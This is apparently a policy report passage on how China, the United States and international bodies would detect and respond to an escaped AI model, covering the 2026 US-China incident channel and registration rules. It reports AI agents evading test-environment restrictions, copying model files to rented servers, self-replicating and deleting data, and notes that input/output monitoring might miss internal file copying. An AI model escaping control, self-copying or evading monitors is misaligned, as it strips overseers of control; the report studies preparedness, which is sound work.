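The clearest official language on loss of control is in the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, and CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, published it in September 2024 under the CAC's guidance. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the first version did not rule out that a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The second version, published in September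 2025, added that a sudden leap in intelligence might happen first, and made "preventing loss of control" part of a governance principle.

This wording is vivid, but an official could not use it to tell when an emergency had begun. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese-language literature, where writers usually treat it as the opposite of control.

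TC260's emergency guide for generative AI services, also issued in September 2025, is the closest thing to an AI contingency plan that China has published. It sets four severity levels and describes what a provider should do in four phases: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. It covers incidents such as AI-generated cyberattacks, model tampering and hidden backdoors. TC260 recommends automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. This could catch a user asking for help with an attack, but it might miss an agent secretly copying files inside the company.

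In May 2026, the CAC and two other central bodies issued a policy document on AI agents. The Straits Times reports that it requires developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the passage reads more like a research programme, because it calls for developing the tools that would make this possible. The document does include plans for registration, testing and recalls for agents in sensitive sectors, but regulators still have to decide which uses to allow there.

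Geopolitechs adds that many Chinese experts consider American fears about runaway agents overstated, because people can limit an agent's computing power, credit and permissions, or switch it off. Events in 2026 weaken this argument. OpenAI also had limits in place, and in August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

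### What registration adds

Since August 2023, China has required providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. This is a version of the model registration that the Venice signatories wanted, but the requirement depends on a service's potential influence on the public rather than on how dangerous the model is. The assessors check, among other things, that the model upholds "core socialist values", does not discriminate and is reliable. A recommended national standard from April 2025 lists 31 risks for them to consider, in areas such as content, commercial fairness and individual rights.

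In an emergency, officials could use the register to find out which company provided a public AI service and to get a file on the model, which would save time if they wanted the service taken offline. Like the registration proposed in Venice, it would be little help in finding escaped copies, or downloaded copies of the many open-weight models that Chinese developers release. A model that a company used only internally might not be on the register.

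### Who would lead the response

The national plan makes the Central Cyberspace Affairs Office, the Party's name for the CAC, responsible for coordinating the response to incidents involving cybersecurity, data and information. It would almost certainly also lead the response to an escaped model. For the most serious emergencies, the Party leadership and the State Council can set up a national command that includes the armed forces. The province where an emergency starts normally takes charge first, but if a model were running in data centres across several provinces, responsibility would soon pass to the central government.

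The Ministry of Emergency Management handles industrial accidents and natural disasters. If an AI system caused an explosion at a chemical plant, the ministry would coordinate the rescue while the CAC dealt with the system. Other ministries must consult it before they seek approval for a specialised national plan, so it would probably have a say in any plan for AI. The ministry's published work with AI is mostly about using it as a tool. *China's emergency management authorities step up use of AI model* (Jiang, 2025) describes a system called Jiu'an that analyses information for the national emergency command headquarters.

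Other bodies hold much of the technical knowledge. CNCERT announced a programme of AI cybersecurity testing in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity* (2026). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, tested 15 Chinese models that write computer code and rated two of them high risk. The China AI Safety and Development Association brings together research institutions and represents China in dealings with foreign safety institutes. It convened the session at which companies updated their safety commitments in July 2025, but the published plan gives it no role in an emergency.

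The best public example of these bodies at work is their response to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026. Central regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. CNCERT warned that it might misinterpret an instruction and delete emails or important business data, and an industry alliance told organisations to shut down any agent that behaved abnormally. The authorities moved fast, but people had chosen to install OpenClaw and could remove it, so the episode didn't test whether the authorities could find a system that nobody admitted to running.

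### What Chinese experts propose

Experts in China have proposed going further than the official texts, but their proposals are not law. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, researchers from Tsinghua, Fudan and Tongji universities, with colleagues in Britain and the United States, call on regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks. Developers would also have to commit in advance to specific safeguards for each level of dangerous capability. The researchers focus mostly on prevention, comparing their approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

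Their suggestions for the later phases are still useful. Cloud companies and the authorities would watch data centres for signs that a model was copying itself, and could cut off the hardware it needed. After an incident, investigators would look for the causes without assigning blame, and staff would rehearse past cases and near misses. An official responding to an escape would probably get more help from the data centre monitoring than from anything in the current register.

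Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a voluntary framework in July 2025 with two kinds of threshold for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. A model that approaches a "yellow line" gets stronger safeguards and closer oversight, and crossing a "red line" can lead to restrictions on its development or release. The thresholds work as tripwires only for companies that choose to adopt them and run the tests.

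*从二阶防控到四阶规避* (Weng, 2025), written at the Central Party School, also proposes preparing for an AI "Chernobyl" with safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) makes the milder point that traditional management methods are hard to adapt to AI safety.

### What outsiders cannot confirm

Outsiders can read the rules but have little evidence of how they work in practice. Only the main contents of the national plan are public, and officials may have a confidential plan for AI. It is unclear whether any government exercise has included a loss-of-control scenario, whether any developer has reported a loss of control, or how many people at the CAC could assess such a report. Incidents that involve state secrets follow separate reporting rules.

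Chinese companies also disclose little. Seventeen of them signed safety commitments in December 2024, including a promise to test models before release, and five more joined the updated version in 2025. But a Concordia AI survey found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of their risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills without publishing the results. A foreign government would therefore have to take China's ability to respond largely on trust, though none of this proves that China is unprepared. Chen's call in September for a national platform to monitor AI risks and give early warnings suggests that officials are aware of weaknesses.

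### The seven questions for a Chinese developer

If the company in country A were Chinese, it would still have to be the first to detect the escape. Whether it had to report on Saturday night would depend on which rule it followed. Under the cybersecurity measures, it could argue that it need not report because nothing had been damaged. The national plan defines an emergency more broadly, which would favour reporting, though the company might doubt that a few large files on a rented server qualified.

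Once the company accepted that the four-hour rule applied, the CAC could know about the incident by early Sunday morning, days before the deadlines in the EU and under most American state laws. The report would include the suspected cause, the weaknesses involved, what the company had tried and what help it needed. This is more than California requires, and much of it would be useful to B and C. But the rules only require the report to go to higher authorities within China, and do not require anyone to share it abroad. If B were the United States, officials could use the new bilateral channel for AI incidents.

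Chinese authorities would have more freedom to act at home than American authorities. The national plan allows them to suspend business operations and requisition property where the law permits, with compensation afterwards, and they could probably make a Chinese cloud provider cut off a customer quickly. These powers would help most if some of the copies were running in China. For copies in B or C, the Chinese government would have to ask for help, as any other foreign government would. The plan encourages exchanges between Chinese and foreign rescue teams but does not commit China to searching a data centre or preserving its logs for another country.

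China's written rules for maintaining emergency plans are stricter than those in the United States. The bodies responsible for the plans must hold regular drills and revise the plans afterwards, and officials who neglect the drills can be held accountable. The published text does not require any drill to involve AI, so an official could meet the requirement with flood drills alone.

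## The US-China channel for AI incidents

Neither American nor Chinese law requires officials to warn the other country if an AI model escapes and turns up there. In September 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for such warnings and a regular dialogue on AI. The channel is the closest official counterpart to the emergency agreements the scientists in Venice wanted, but each government has published only a few lines about it.

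### How the two governments reached the agreement

The United States and China held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the delegations mismatched, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's team included political and foreign policy officials. More than two years passed without another meeting. Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to start a new intergovernmental dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

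In July, Reuters' sources expected US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to lead the American side in AI talks with China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, three days before Xi's state visit began. The proposal left out chip export controls, a long-running dispute between the two countries (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The AI discussions took place during wider trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

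Beijing did not say at first whether it accepted the proposal, but it agreed to a channel within a week. Agreeing was probably easier because neither side had to promise much.

### Two accounts of one agreement

The White House published the American version late on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November. The White House also announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

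On 26 September the Chinese government published a list of eight agreed outcomes. In the seventh, the two sides agree to establish a "China-US AI dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to a CCTV News report carried in China Youth Online's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026). The dialogue's next session is to be in November. The Chinese and US versions match in substance. Both governments call the November meeting the "next" one, so they apparently count the September talks as the first.

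The White House wrote that both sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence and mentions no such agreement. The two names probably cover the same systems for now, because Trump's administration applies its term to AI in general. But a later official who wanted to avoid sending a warning could argue that a fairly simple agent that had wiped a hospital's records was not "super intelligence". A shared definition in the channel's rules would prevent this.

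The Chinese statement adds that the two countries' armed forces will soon sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. It lists the memorandum separately from the AI channel, so a warning about a company's model and a call between generals might go through different offices. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that such mechanisms suggest an effort to make stable relations between the countries last. The report, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), found no major breakthroughs at the summit.

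On 28 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the United Nations should remain the main forum for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States through the new dialogue, according to Xinhua.

### Is the channel working?

Bessent gave the fullest American account in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also expected a direct channel for either country to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. The public Chinese summary of the agreement does not mention testing before release or human judgement, so the evidence for these parts of the agenda comes only from Bessent.

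The arrangements were still unfinished at that point. Shi and Liu (2026), in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, report that Bessent said the two countries were "currently establishing" the dialogue. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that the governments had not announced a date for the next session.

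Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Xi and President Joe Biden had endorsed a narrower principle in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Reuters account, published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention the incident channel.

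It is therefore unclear whether the November session took place. Officials may have met privately or counted their discussions around the Shenzhen summit as the session. By early December there was no public sign that the channel had opened, so emergency planners should treat it as agreed but not yet available.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be a natural occasion to announce progress. But the tariff cuts and trade truce left over from Shenzhen may take up most of their time. The channel also depends on US-China relations, and both sides keep finding new grievances. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent called the American lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

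### What the governments have not published

Neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel. The Treasury negotiated it, but would be an odd recipient for a technical warning, especially outside office hours. Other American responsibilities for AI and national security are spread across the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department handles AI, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) would probably lead the response to an escaped model. A message sent to the wrong ministry could be delayed for hours, as OpenAI's email to Australia was.

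They have not published a notification threshold either. Bessent spoke of "serious incidents", which could include a model copying itself without permission or cover only models that have caused damage. According to Newsroom America's summary of his speech, each country would send alerts about its own models. Under that wording, a country attacked by a model it could not identify might have no agreed way to report the attack. It is also unclear whether China would have to report an incident involving a Chinese company's open-weight model run by someone in a third country.

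There is no public list of what a notice must contain, and no public rule about what the receiving government should do with one. That government might have to reply within an hour or search its data centres, or it might not have to do anything.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since hostile states could misuse the contact details and technical procedures of a crisis line. The two governments may also have agreed on more than they have announced. But a secret threshold would work badly, because AI companies usually learn of an incident first and need to know what to report.

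### How earlier crisis lines worked

The best-known precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed on in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, diplomatic messages had travelled too slowly for a nuclear confrontation. Soviet diplomats in Washington gave theirs to a telegraph company's messenger. Leaders used the hotline to try to calm later crises, including the Six Day War and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, according to a Lawfare article that called for a similar line for AI.

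In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a different kind of link, the nuclear risk reduction centres. Their staff are on duty around the clock and exchange short, formatted messages required by arms control agreements. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, sees merit in this model for AI, partly because writing a standard form would force the US and Chinese governments to think through the technical and organisational details. The centres also handle ordinary messages, so their staff get used to the system before a crisis.

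Copying the design would not be enough, because a risk reduction centre passes on only what its government knows. Frontier AI models, unlike missiles, belong to companies, so the US government may know nothing about an AI incident. Some of the 2026 break-ins became public only because the developers reported them. Al-Sayed argues that a channel is pointless unless states also regulate their AI companies and hold them accountable. That slightly overstates the case, since a company can still choose to tell its government, but she is right that the channel can carry no more information than companies supply.

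Existing crisis communication links between the United States and China have a worse record than those between the United States and the Soviet Union. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Washington and Beijing have negotiated several agreements on crisis communication, but Beijing rarely uses the links during a crisis. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon entered American airspace, Chinese officials refused to answer calls from their US counterparts.

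Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University attributes this to how the Chinese government makes decisions. She writes that nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days or longer. If she is right, a better telephone line will not help. Participants at a workshop on nuclear hotlines discussed the same weakness, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations*. David Helvey, a former Pentagon official, described a gap between how crisis lines are designed to work and how they perform under pressure. Much depends on whether the people at each end already have the authority to act.

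However, a warning about an AI incident requires less from the receiver than a crisis conversation does. During the balloon incident, the Americans wanted to talk to a senior official. If they send Beijing a list of compromised servers, Chinese engineers can use it even if nobody replies. Freeman's objection is more serious when China has to send the warning. Chinese rules on cybersecurity incidents might require a developer to inform the authorities within hours, but officials could then wait days for permission to tell Washington.

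*Call me maybe*, a preliminary survey of hotlines, found a clear theory of how they should help but little empirical evidence that they do. It is hard to know whether a crisis would have turned out worse without one. The limited evidence is a reason not to expect too much from the channel, but a hotline is cheap enough to be worthwhile even if it prevents few disasters.

### Shared criteria and regular contact

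In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the United States and China have not agreed which incidents call for a warning or what each side should do after receiving one. Until they do, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Others put more weight on regular contact. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking before they need to. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue that draws on the two militaries' regular talks about safety at sea. They conclude from such precedents that the two governments can sustain a dialogue if the meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides benefit.

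*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a similarly modest channel, which would be voluntary, have only two members, and carry only technical information about incidents. Officials would keep it "operationally warm" by exchanging messages outside emergencies, such as a monthly test message or short notes about near misses that were no longer sensitive.

Shared criteria help officials decide when to send a warning, and regular contact helps the receiving government judge whether to believe it. Regular contact is easier to start, because the governments can exchange test messages while they are still arguing about definitions. A purely voluntary channel lets a government stay silent, and it will be most tempted to do so about the most embarrassing incidents, which may also be the most dangerous.

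### An American model on Chinese servers

Suppose country A is the United States and country B is China. On Sunday the company in California finds that its agent has copied the model's files to rented servers near Shanghai, where a copy seems to be running. The company has withdrawn the agent's passwords, but the copy is still active. Nobody knows whether the agent acted on its own or a thief was using it.

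The company phones Washington, although no federal law clearly requires it to. An official there has to decide whether to warn Beijing. The official has a strong reason to hesitate, because the files may be among the most valuable in the American AI industry and a useful warning would tell the Chinese government exactly where to find them. Chinese officials could promise to delete the copy but secretly keep another for study, and the Americans would have great difficulty checking.

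Saying nothing is also risky. If the copy breaks into a Chinese electricity company on Monday, investigators may trace the attack to an American model and then discover that Washington had known about the copy since Sunday. A claim that the attack was an accident would then be much less convincing.

A good notice would briefly identify the rented accounts, give a digital fingerprint of the files, and state that the copy is running without the company's permission for reasons still under investigation. It would include a warning that the model can find and exploit software flaws and that withdrawing its passwords has not stopped it, along with a request that China isolate the servers and preserve the logs. The CAC could then have the cloud provider suspend the accounts that night and warn power companies and hospitals what to look for.

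But Chinese officials might read the same notice as evidence of an attack. An American model with hacking skills is inside a Chinese data centre, and the US government knows which accounts it is using. A secret American cyber operation that had gone wrong would look much the same, and its planners would have a strong reason to call it an accident.

They might also suspect that the notice was cover for a planned attack. A government could report a runaway model before attacking, so that its rival would hold back while the damage spread. Even the request to isolate servers could look like a trick if a Chinese ministry or bank used the same data centre.

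Such a misreading could have terrible consequences. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), US and Chinese security experts say that an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave leaders minutes to decide whether their rival had attacked. Al-Sayed notes that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review suggests the US might use nuclear weapons in response to some severe non-nuclear attacks, possibly including cyberattacks.

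The notice would be easier to believe because it would arrive before any damage and because Chinese engineers could check the fingerprint against the files on the servers. A match would identify the model but not who had sent it. Chinese officials would also have some reason to trust the notice if the channel had carried dozens of routine, accurate messages over the previous year.

The agreement in Shenzhen might also help a little. If both countries have promised to keep humans involved in major military operations, Washington can say that nobody ordered the model into China and that American policy would forbid an autonomous attack, though Beijing would still have to trust that this was true. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants the two governments to define "meaningful human control" together, because otherwise they could use the phrase for quite different levels of autonomy.

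### Did the scientists influence the agreement?

Jiang had proposed a dedicated US-China military hotline for AI incidents a week or two before Bessent made his offer. Either government could use it to tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Jiang takes part in an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run since 2019. Reuters reported that the dialogue's work "helps inform official discussions", which is the best evidence that unofficial talks influenced the September agreement.

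The evidence is still fairly weak. Reuters does not explain which officials used the dialogue's work or how, and neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals. Jiang also wanted a military line, whereas the governments dealt with AI incidents and military communication separately. Officials had already been preparing for AI talks for months when the proposal came out.

The dialogue may have had more influence on an earlier agreement. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits the dialogue's five years of discussions with laying the groundwork for the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. This claim calls for some caution because Brookings is describing the success of its own project, but it is plausible because the participants had worked on military AI for years before the statement.

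The documented links are weaker for IDAIS, the series of meetings behind the Venice statement. In June 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) supported its case by quoting the scientists' Beijing statement, but the quoted sentence warns of catastrophic risks and does not mention a hotline. The quotation shows that one advocate of a hotline had read the scientists' statement, but no public record shows that Bessent's staff or Chinese negotiators had read either text. It is also unknown what senior Chinese officials did with the statements that IDAIS brought them.

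Otherwise the case for influence rests on similar ideas and timing. The Venice signatories asked for incident reporting, and in April 2026 the London signatories wrote that the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. A month later Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue. This order of events is consistent with influence, but there are simpler explanations. The idea may have come from the famous Cold War hotline, since journalists were already comparing the proposed channel to a "red telephone" before the summit. By September the break-ins had given both governments a new reason to want warnings.

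The unofficial dialogues probably made the idea more familiar and gave officials some ready-made proposals, which is useful even if nobody in government ever credits them. Current evidence that the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue contributed to the agreement is stronger than the evidence for IDAIS, but it doesn't show that either caused it.

### The seven questions for the channel

| Question | What the governments have made public | What outside experts suggest |
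|---|---|---|
| Detection | No duty on anyone to look for incidents | Regulate AI companies so that governments learn of incidents (Al-Sayed) |
| Threshold | "Serious incidents", undefined | Shared criteria for when to send a notice (LaRoche) |
| Notice | Directly between the two governments and "promptly"; no deadline | A military hotline for AI incidents (Jiang) |
| Content | No list | Short messages in a fixed format (Al-Sayed) |
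| Authority | No named office on either side | Officials with authority to act, delegated in advance (the hotline workshop) |
| Assistance | No promise of help | None in the most modest design, which is limited to communication |
| Upkeep | A dialogue, with a session due in November; no announced exercises | Regular meetings and routine messages (Godek and Elmgren; *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*) |

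The clearest point of agreement is that the two governments should warn each other directly. Neither has promised assistance, which would matter most in the Shanghai case, because Washington could ask Beijing to isolate the servers but could not point to any commitment to do so.

A channel between two countries is easier to agree on and run, but it leaves out all other countries. If the agent had sent another copy to country C, the United States and China could warn each other within the hour without being obliged to tell C.

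## International bodies that could coordinate a response

If an AI model escaped to the United States, China and a third country, someone would have to warn the third country even if the other two warned each other. The Venice signatories wanted an international body to bring national AI authorities together, and several existing bodies could take on that role. A network links the AI institutes of nine countries and the European Union. The OECD collects information on AI incidents. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and a forum where governments discuss it, and China is setting up an organisation of its own. None of these bodies has announced a duty or power to direct the response to an AI emergency.

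| Body | Members | Legal basis | Permanent staff | Role during an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU, without China | Voluntary cooperation, no treaty | No secretariat announced; Britain coordinates | None announced |
| OECD | Mostly rich democracies, including the United States but not China | A treaty, but its AI reporting framework is not binding | A secretariat in Paris | Collects information |
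| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | General Assembly resolution | UN staff support it | Can publish evidence, but makes no policy recommendations |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN member states | General Assembly resolution | UN staff support it | None; it next meets in May 2027 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories | A founding agreement | Still being set up | None announced |

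### The network of AI institutes

The institutes began working together in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The new name drops "safety" and describes the work more accurately, since the members mainly try to agree on how to test AI models and compare the results.

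When the members met in Seoul in July 2026, they had just completed their first guide, which is for independent evaluators. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping logs. The members plan to work on AI agents next. Some also run tests together. For example, the Singaporean and South Korean institutes tested whether AI agents can do routine tasks without leaking data.

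This work would help somewhat in an emergency. If country A's institute warned country B's that an escaped model could break into power companies, B's staff would know what kind of test the warning was based on and might know the people who ran it. But the network cannot give an institute powers it lacks at home, and participants at the Athens Roundtable found that most institutes have no enforcement powers. The network's members have also thought more about sharing methods than about sharing dangerous details. Canada's institute recommends that evaluators be as open as possible but withhold sensitive material on cyberattacks and weapons. That is sensible for a published test report, but B might need those details to defend itself.

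China's absence from the network is a bigger gap. Chinese experts can talk to its members through the China AI Safety and Development Association, but only from outside. The American institute, CAISI, is part of NIST, the US standards agency, which announced that CAISI would use the network's discussions to advocate for US interests and for rigorous measurement (NIST, 2026). Any national institute might do the same, but the announcement suggests that the US government sees the network as a place to shape testing methods rather than as the beginnings of an emergency authority.

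### What the OECD collects

The OECD has done the most detailed work on what an incident report should contain. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, took 88 possible criteria from four existing systems and kept 29. Seven are compulsory:

- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system is related to it
- who is submitting the report
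- supporting material
- severity, on a scale from "hazard" to "disaster"
- the type of harm

The date, the country, the AI system's name and version, its developer and any action taken so far are all optional, so a report could be complete without identifying the model or where it was running. This makes sense for a database that accepts reports from people with partial information, but officials in B could do little with a report that lacked these details. Perset and colleagues allow governments to make more of the criteria compulsory, and an emergency version of the form would need to do so.

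The framework's definitions are more promising. It defines an "AI incident" as an event that has led to harm, such as an injury or the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an "AI hazard" as something that could plausibly lead to such harm. An escaped model that had not yet hurt anyone would probably qualify as a hazard, but it would not have to be reported as an incident under California's law, or perhaps under the EU's AI Act.

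The framework is meant to let anyone report, including officials, employees, users and victims. That is useful because outsiders discovered some of OpenAI's incidents. But the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, the database that is supposed to use the framework, started by gathering cases from the press. The OECD's *AI Incidents* acknowledges that these cases are probably only a small subset of all incidents. The OECD also planned to accept reports directly, but it is unclear whether it has begun. A monitor that relies on the news would have picked up the Medicare portal break-in more than three months after it happened.

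Perset and colleagues write that the framework does not tell developers or governments what to do after an incident. At a panel in New Delhi in February 2026, the moderator asked the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, whether an international incident response centre should be a priority. He replied that the framework could evolve into one over time, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). The centre would coordinate alerts between governments and AI laboratories, and companies would not face legal or commercial penalties for reporting in good faith.

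This comes closer to the Venice proposal than anything the other bodies have announced, but Cormann gave no date or budget for it. The centre he described would mainly pass on warnings, and even that would require staff on duty at night and a contact point in every country that might host a copy of a model. The OECD cannot protect companies from penalties unless its members change their laws, and a prosecutor or a victim might still want to use a report in court.

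China is not a member of the OECD, but it might still agree to exchange incident reports through the organisation. The OECD already runs a portal for recalls of faulty products that covers 47 jurisdictions, more than the OECD has members.

### The UN's panel and the Geneva meeting

Nearly every country belongs to the UN, but its AI bodies are new and have narrow tasks. Its scientific panel presented its first report in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the evidence. The panel can publish briefs between its annual reports, and it has already examined the OpenAI break-in. It could help governments understand an emergency afterwards, but it would be poorly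 suited to running the response.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The second will take place in New York in May 2027, so an emergency in December 2026 would fall between sessions. The Dialogue's mandate does not currently extend beyond the second session.

The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting. Governments ranked building countries' capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The two aims are compatible in an emergency, because a country that cannot search its own data centres also endangers its neighbours. But governments that mainly want access to AI may not hurry to negotiate a shutdown procedure.

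The most relevant proposal in the session on safety came from Costa Rica's representative, who suggested that countries keep their own laws but agree, before the 2027 meeting, on shared terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports that work across borders, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. Syed Ahmed of the technology company Infosys explained why this would be hard. His firm had tried to use AI to match up different countries' rules and found that the same word could require different things. "Transparency" means an explainable model in one international standard, but under the EU's AI Act it means evidence such as system logs. The term "serious incident" could easily cause the same problem.

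Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told the session that the Dialogue was "not a top-down platform". He wants it to help different national approaches work together. Tanner and colleagues quote a participant in a later expert discussion who compared the UN's most plausible role to an orchestra conductor's. For AI emergencies, this could mean the UN keeps a list of contact points in every country while the institutes supply technical advice, but no government has given the UN this task.

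### China's organisation and regional networks

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. It will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Unlike the network of institutes, it has a formal founding agreement, so its members could in principle give it emergency duties. So far China has presented it as a way for countries to build up their own AI industries. In a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and saw it as more of a show than a source of clear commitments. A warning sent through it would not reach the United States, where leading AI developers are based, or its Western allies.

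Southeast Asian governments have set up the ASEAN AI Safety Network, but it is unclear whether its mandate covers incidents. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, whose government led ASEAN when the network was founded, spoke in New Delhi about fraud, deepfakes and the need for national agencies that can enforce rules. He argued that without such agencies, even the best standards would be strong only on paper. Regional bodies need these agencies as much as global ones do, because a network of national authorities is of little use if its members don't have any.

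### What the United States would accept

The United States belongs to the OECD and the network of institutes, but it sent only a working-level delegation to the Geneva meeting, where a White House adviser spoke about adopting AI and economic growth. On 19 November 2026, President Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House press pool reports, gives the phrase as "robust regulation". Trump was rejecting international rules in particular if the first wording is right, and strict rules of any kind if the second is. Either way, he would be very unlikely to accept an international body that could order an American company to shut down a model.

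Trump might still accept a warning system, which does not restrict what a company may build. In the same speech he said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, and two months earlier he had agreed to the incident channel with China. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping, speaking in Shenzhen, called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Trump also called for cooperation, but its account describes no specific safety mechanism. The two governments could probably support voluntary notices and technical exchanges. They would find it harder to agree on which body should host the system, because China prefers the UN and Trump distrusts global governance.

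### Is incident reporting the easiest place to start?

Many experts think rival states should begin with incident reporting. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), points to similar reporting rules in China, California and New York. It argues that for a new technology, states usually start with narrow, practical measures and build on them, rather than starting with a complete set of rules, as they did in aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance. The article suggests a standard definition of a critical AI incident and a reporting deadline of about 72 hours.

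*Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project in Geneva by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, also found incident reporting among the most feasible kinds of cooperation in the near future, based on expert surveys and interviews. The researchers reason that governments can share reports without revealing sensitive details or giving others access to computing power. Shared reporting also has some support among people who work for competing companies. Staff of Alibaba, Huawei, OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which lists shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents as a priority. They took part as individuals and did not commit their employers.

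There is less agreement on definitions than the GCSP article suggests. The article describes California's law as covering stolen model weights and loss of control, but doesn't mention that someone has to be hurt first. Definitions also differ at the international level. In October 2026, US agencies published voluntary guidance that defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's controls (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Such an action counts even if nobody outside the company is affected.

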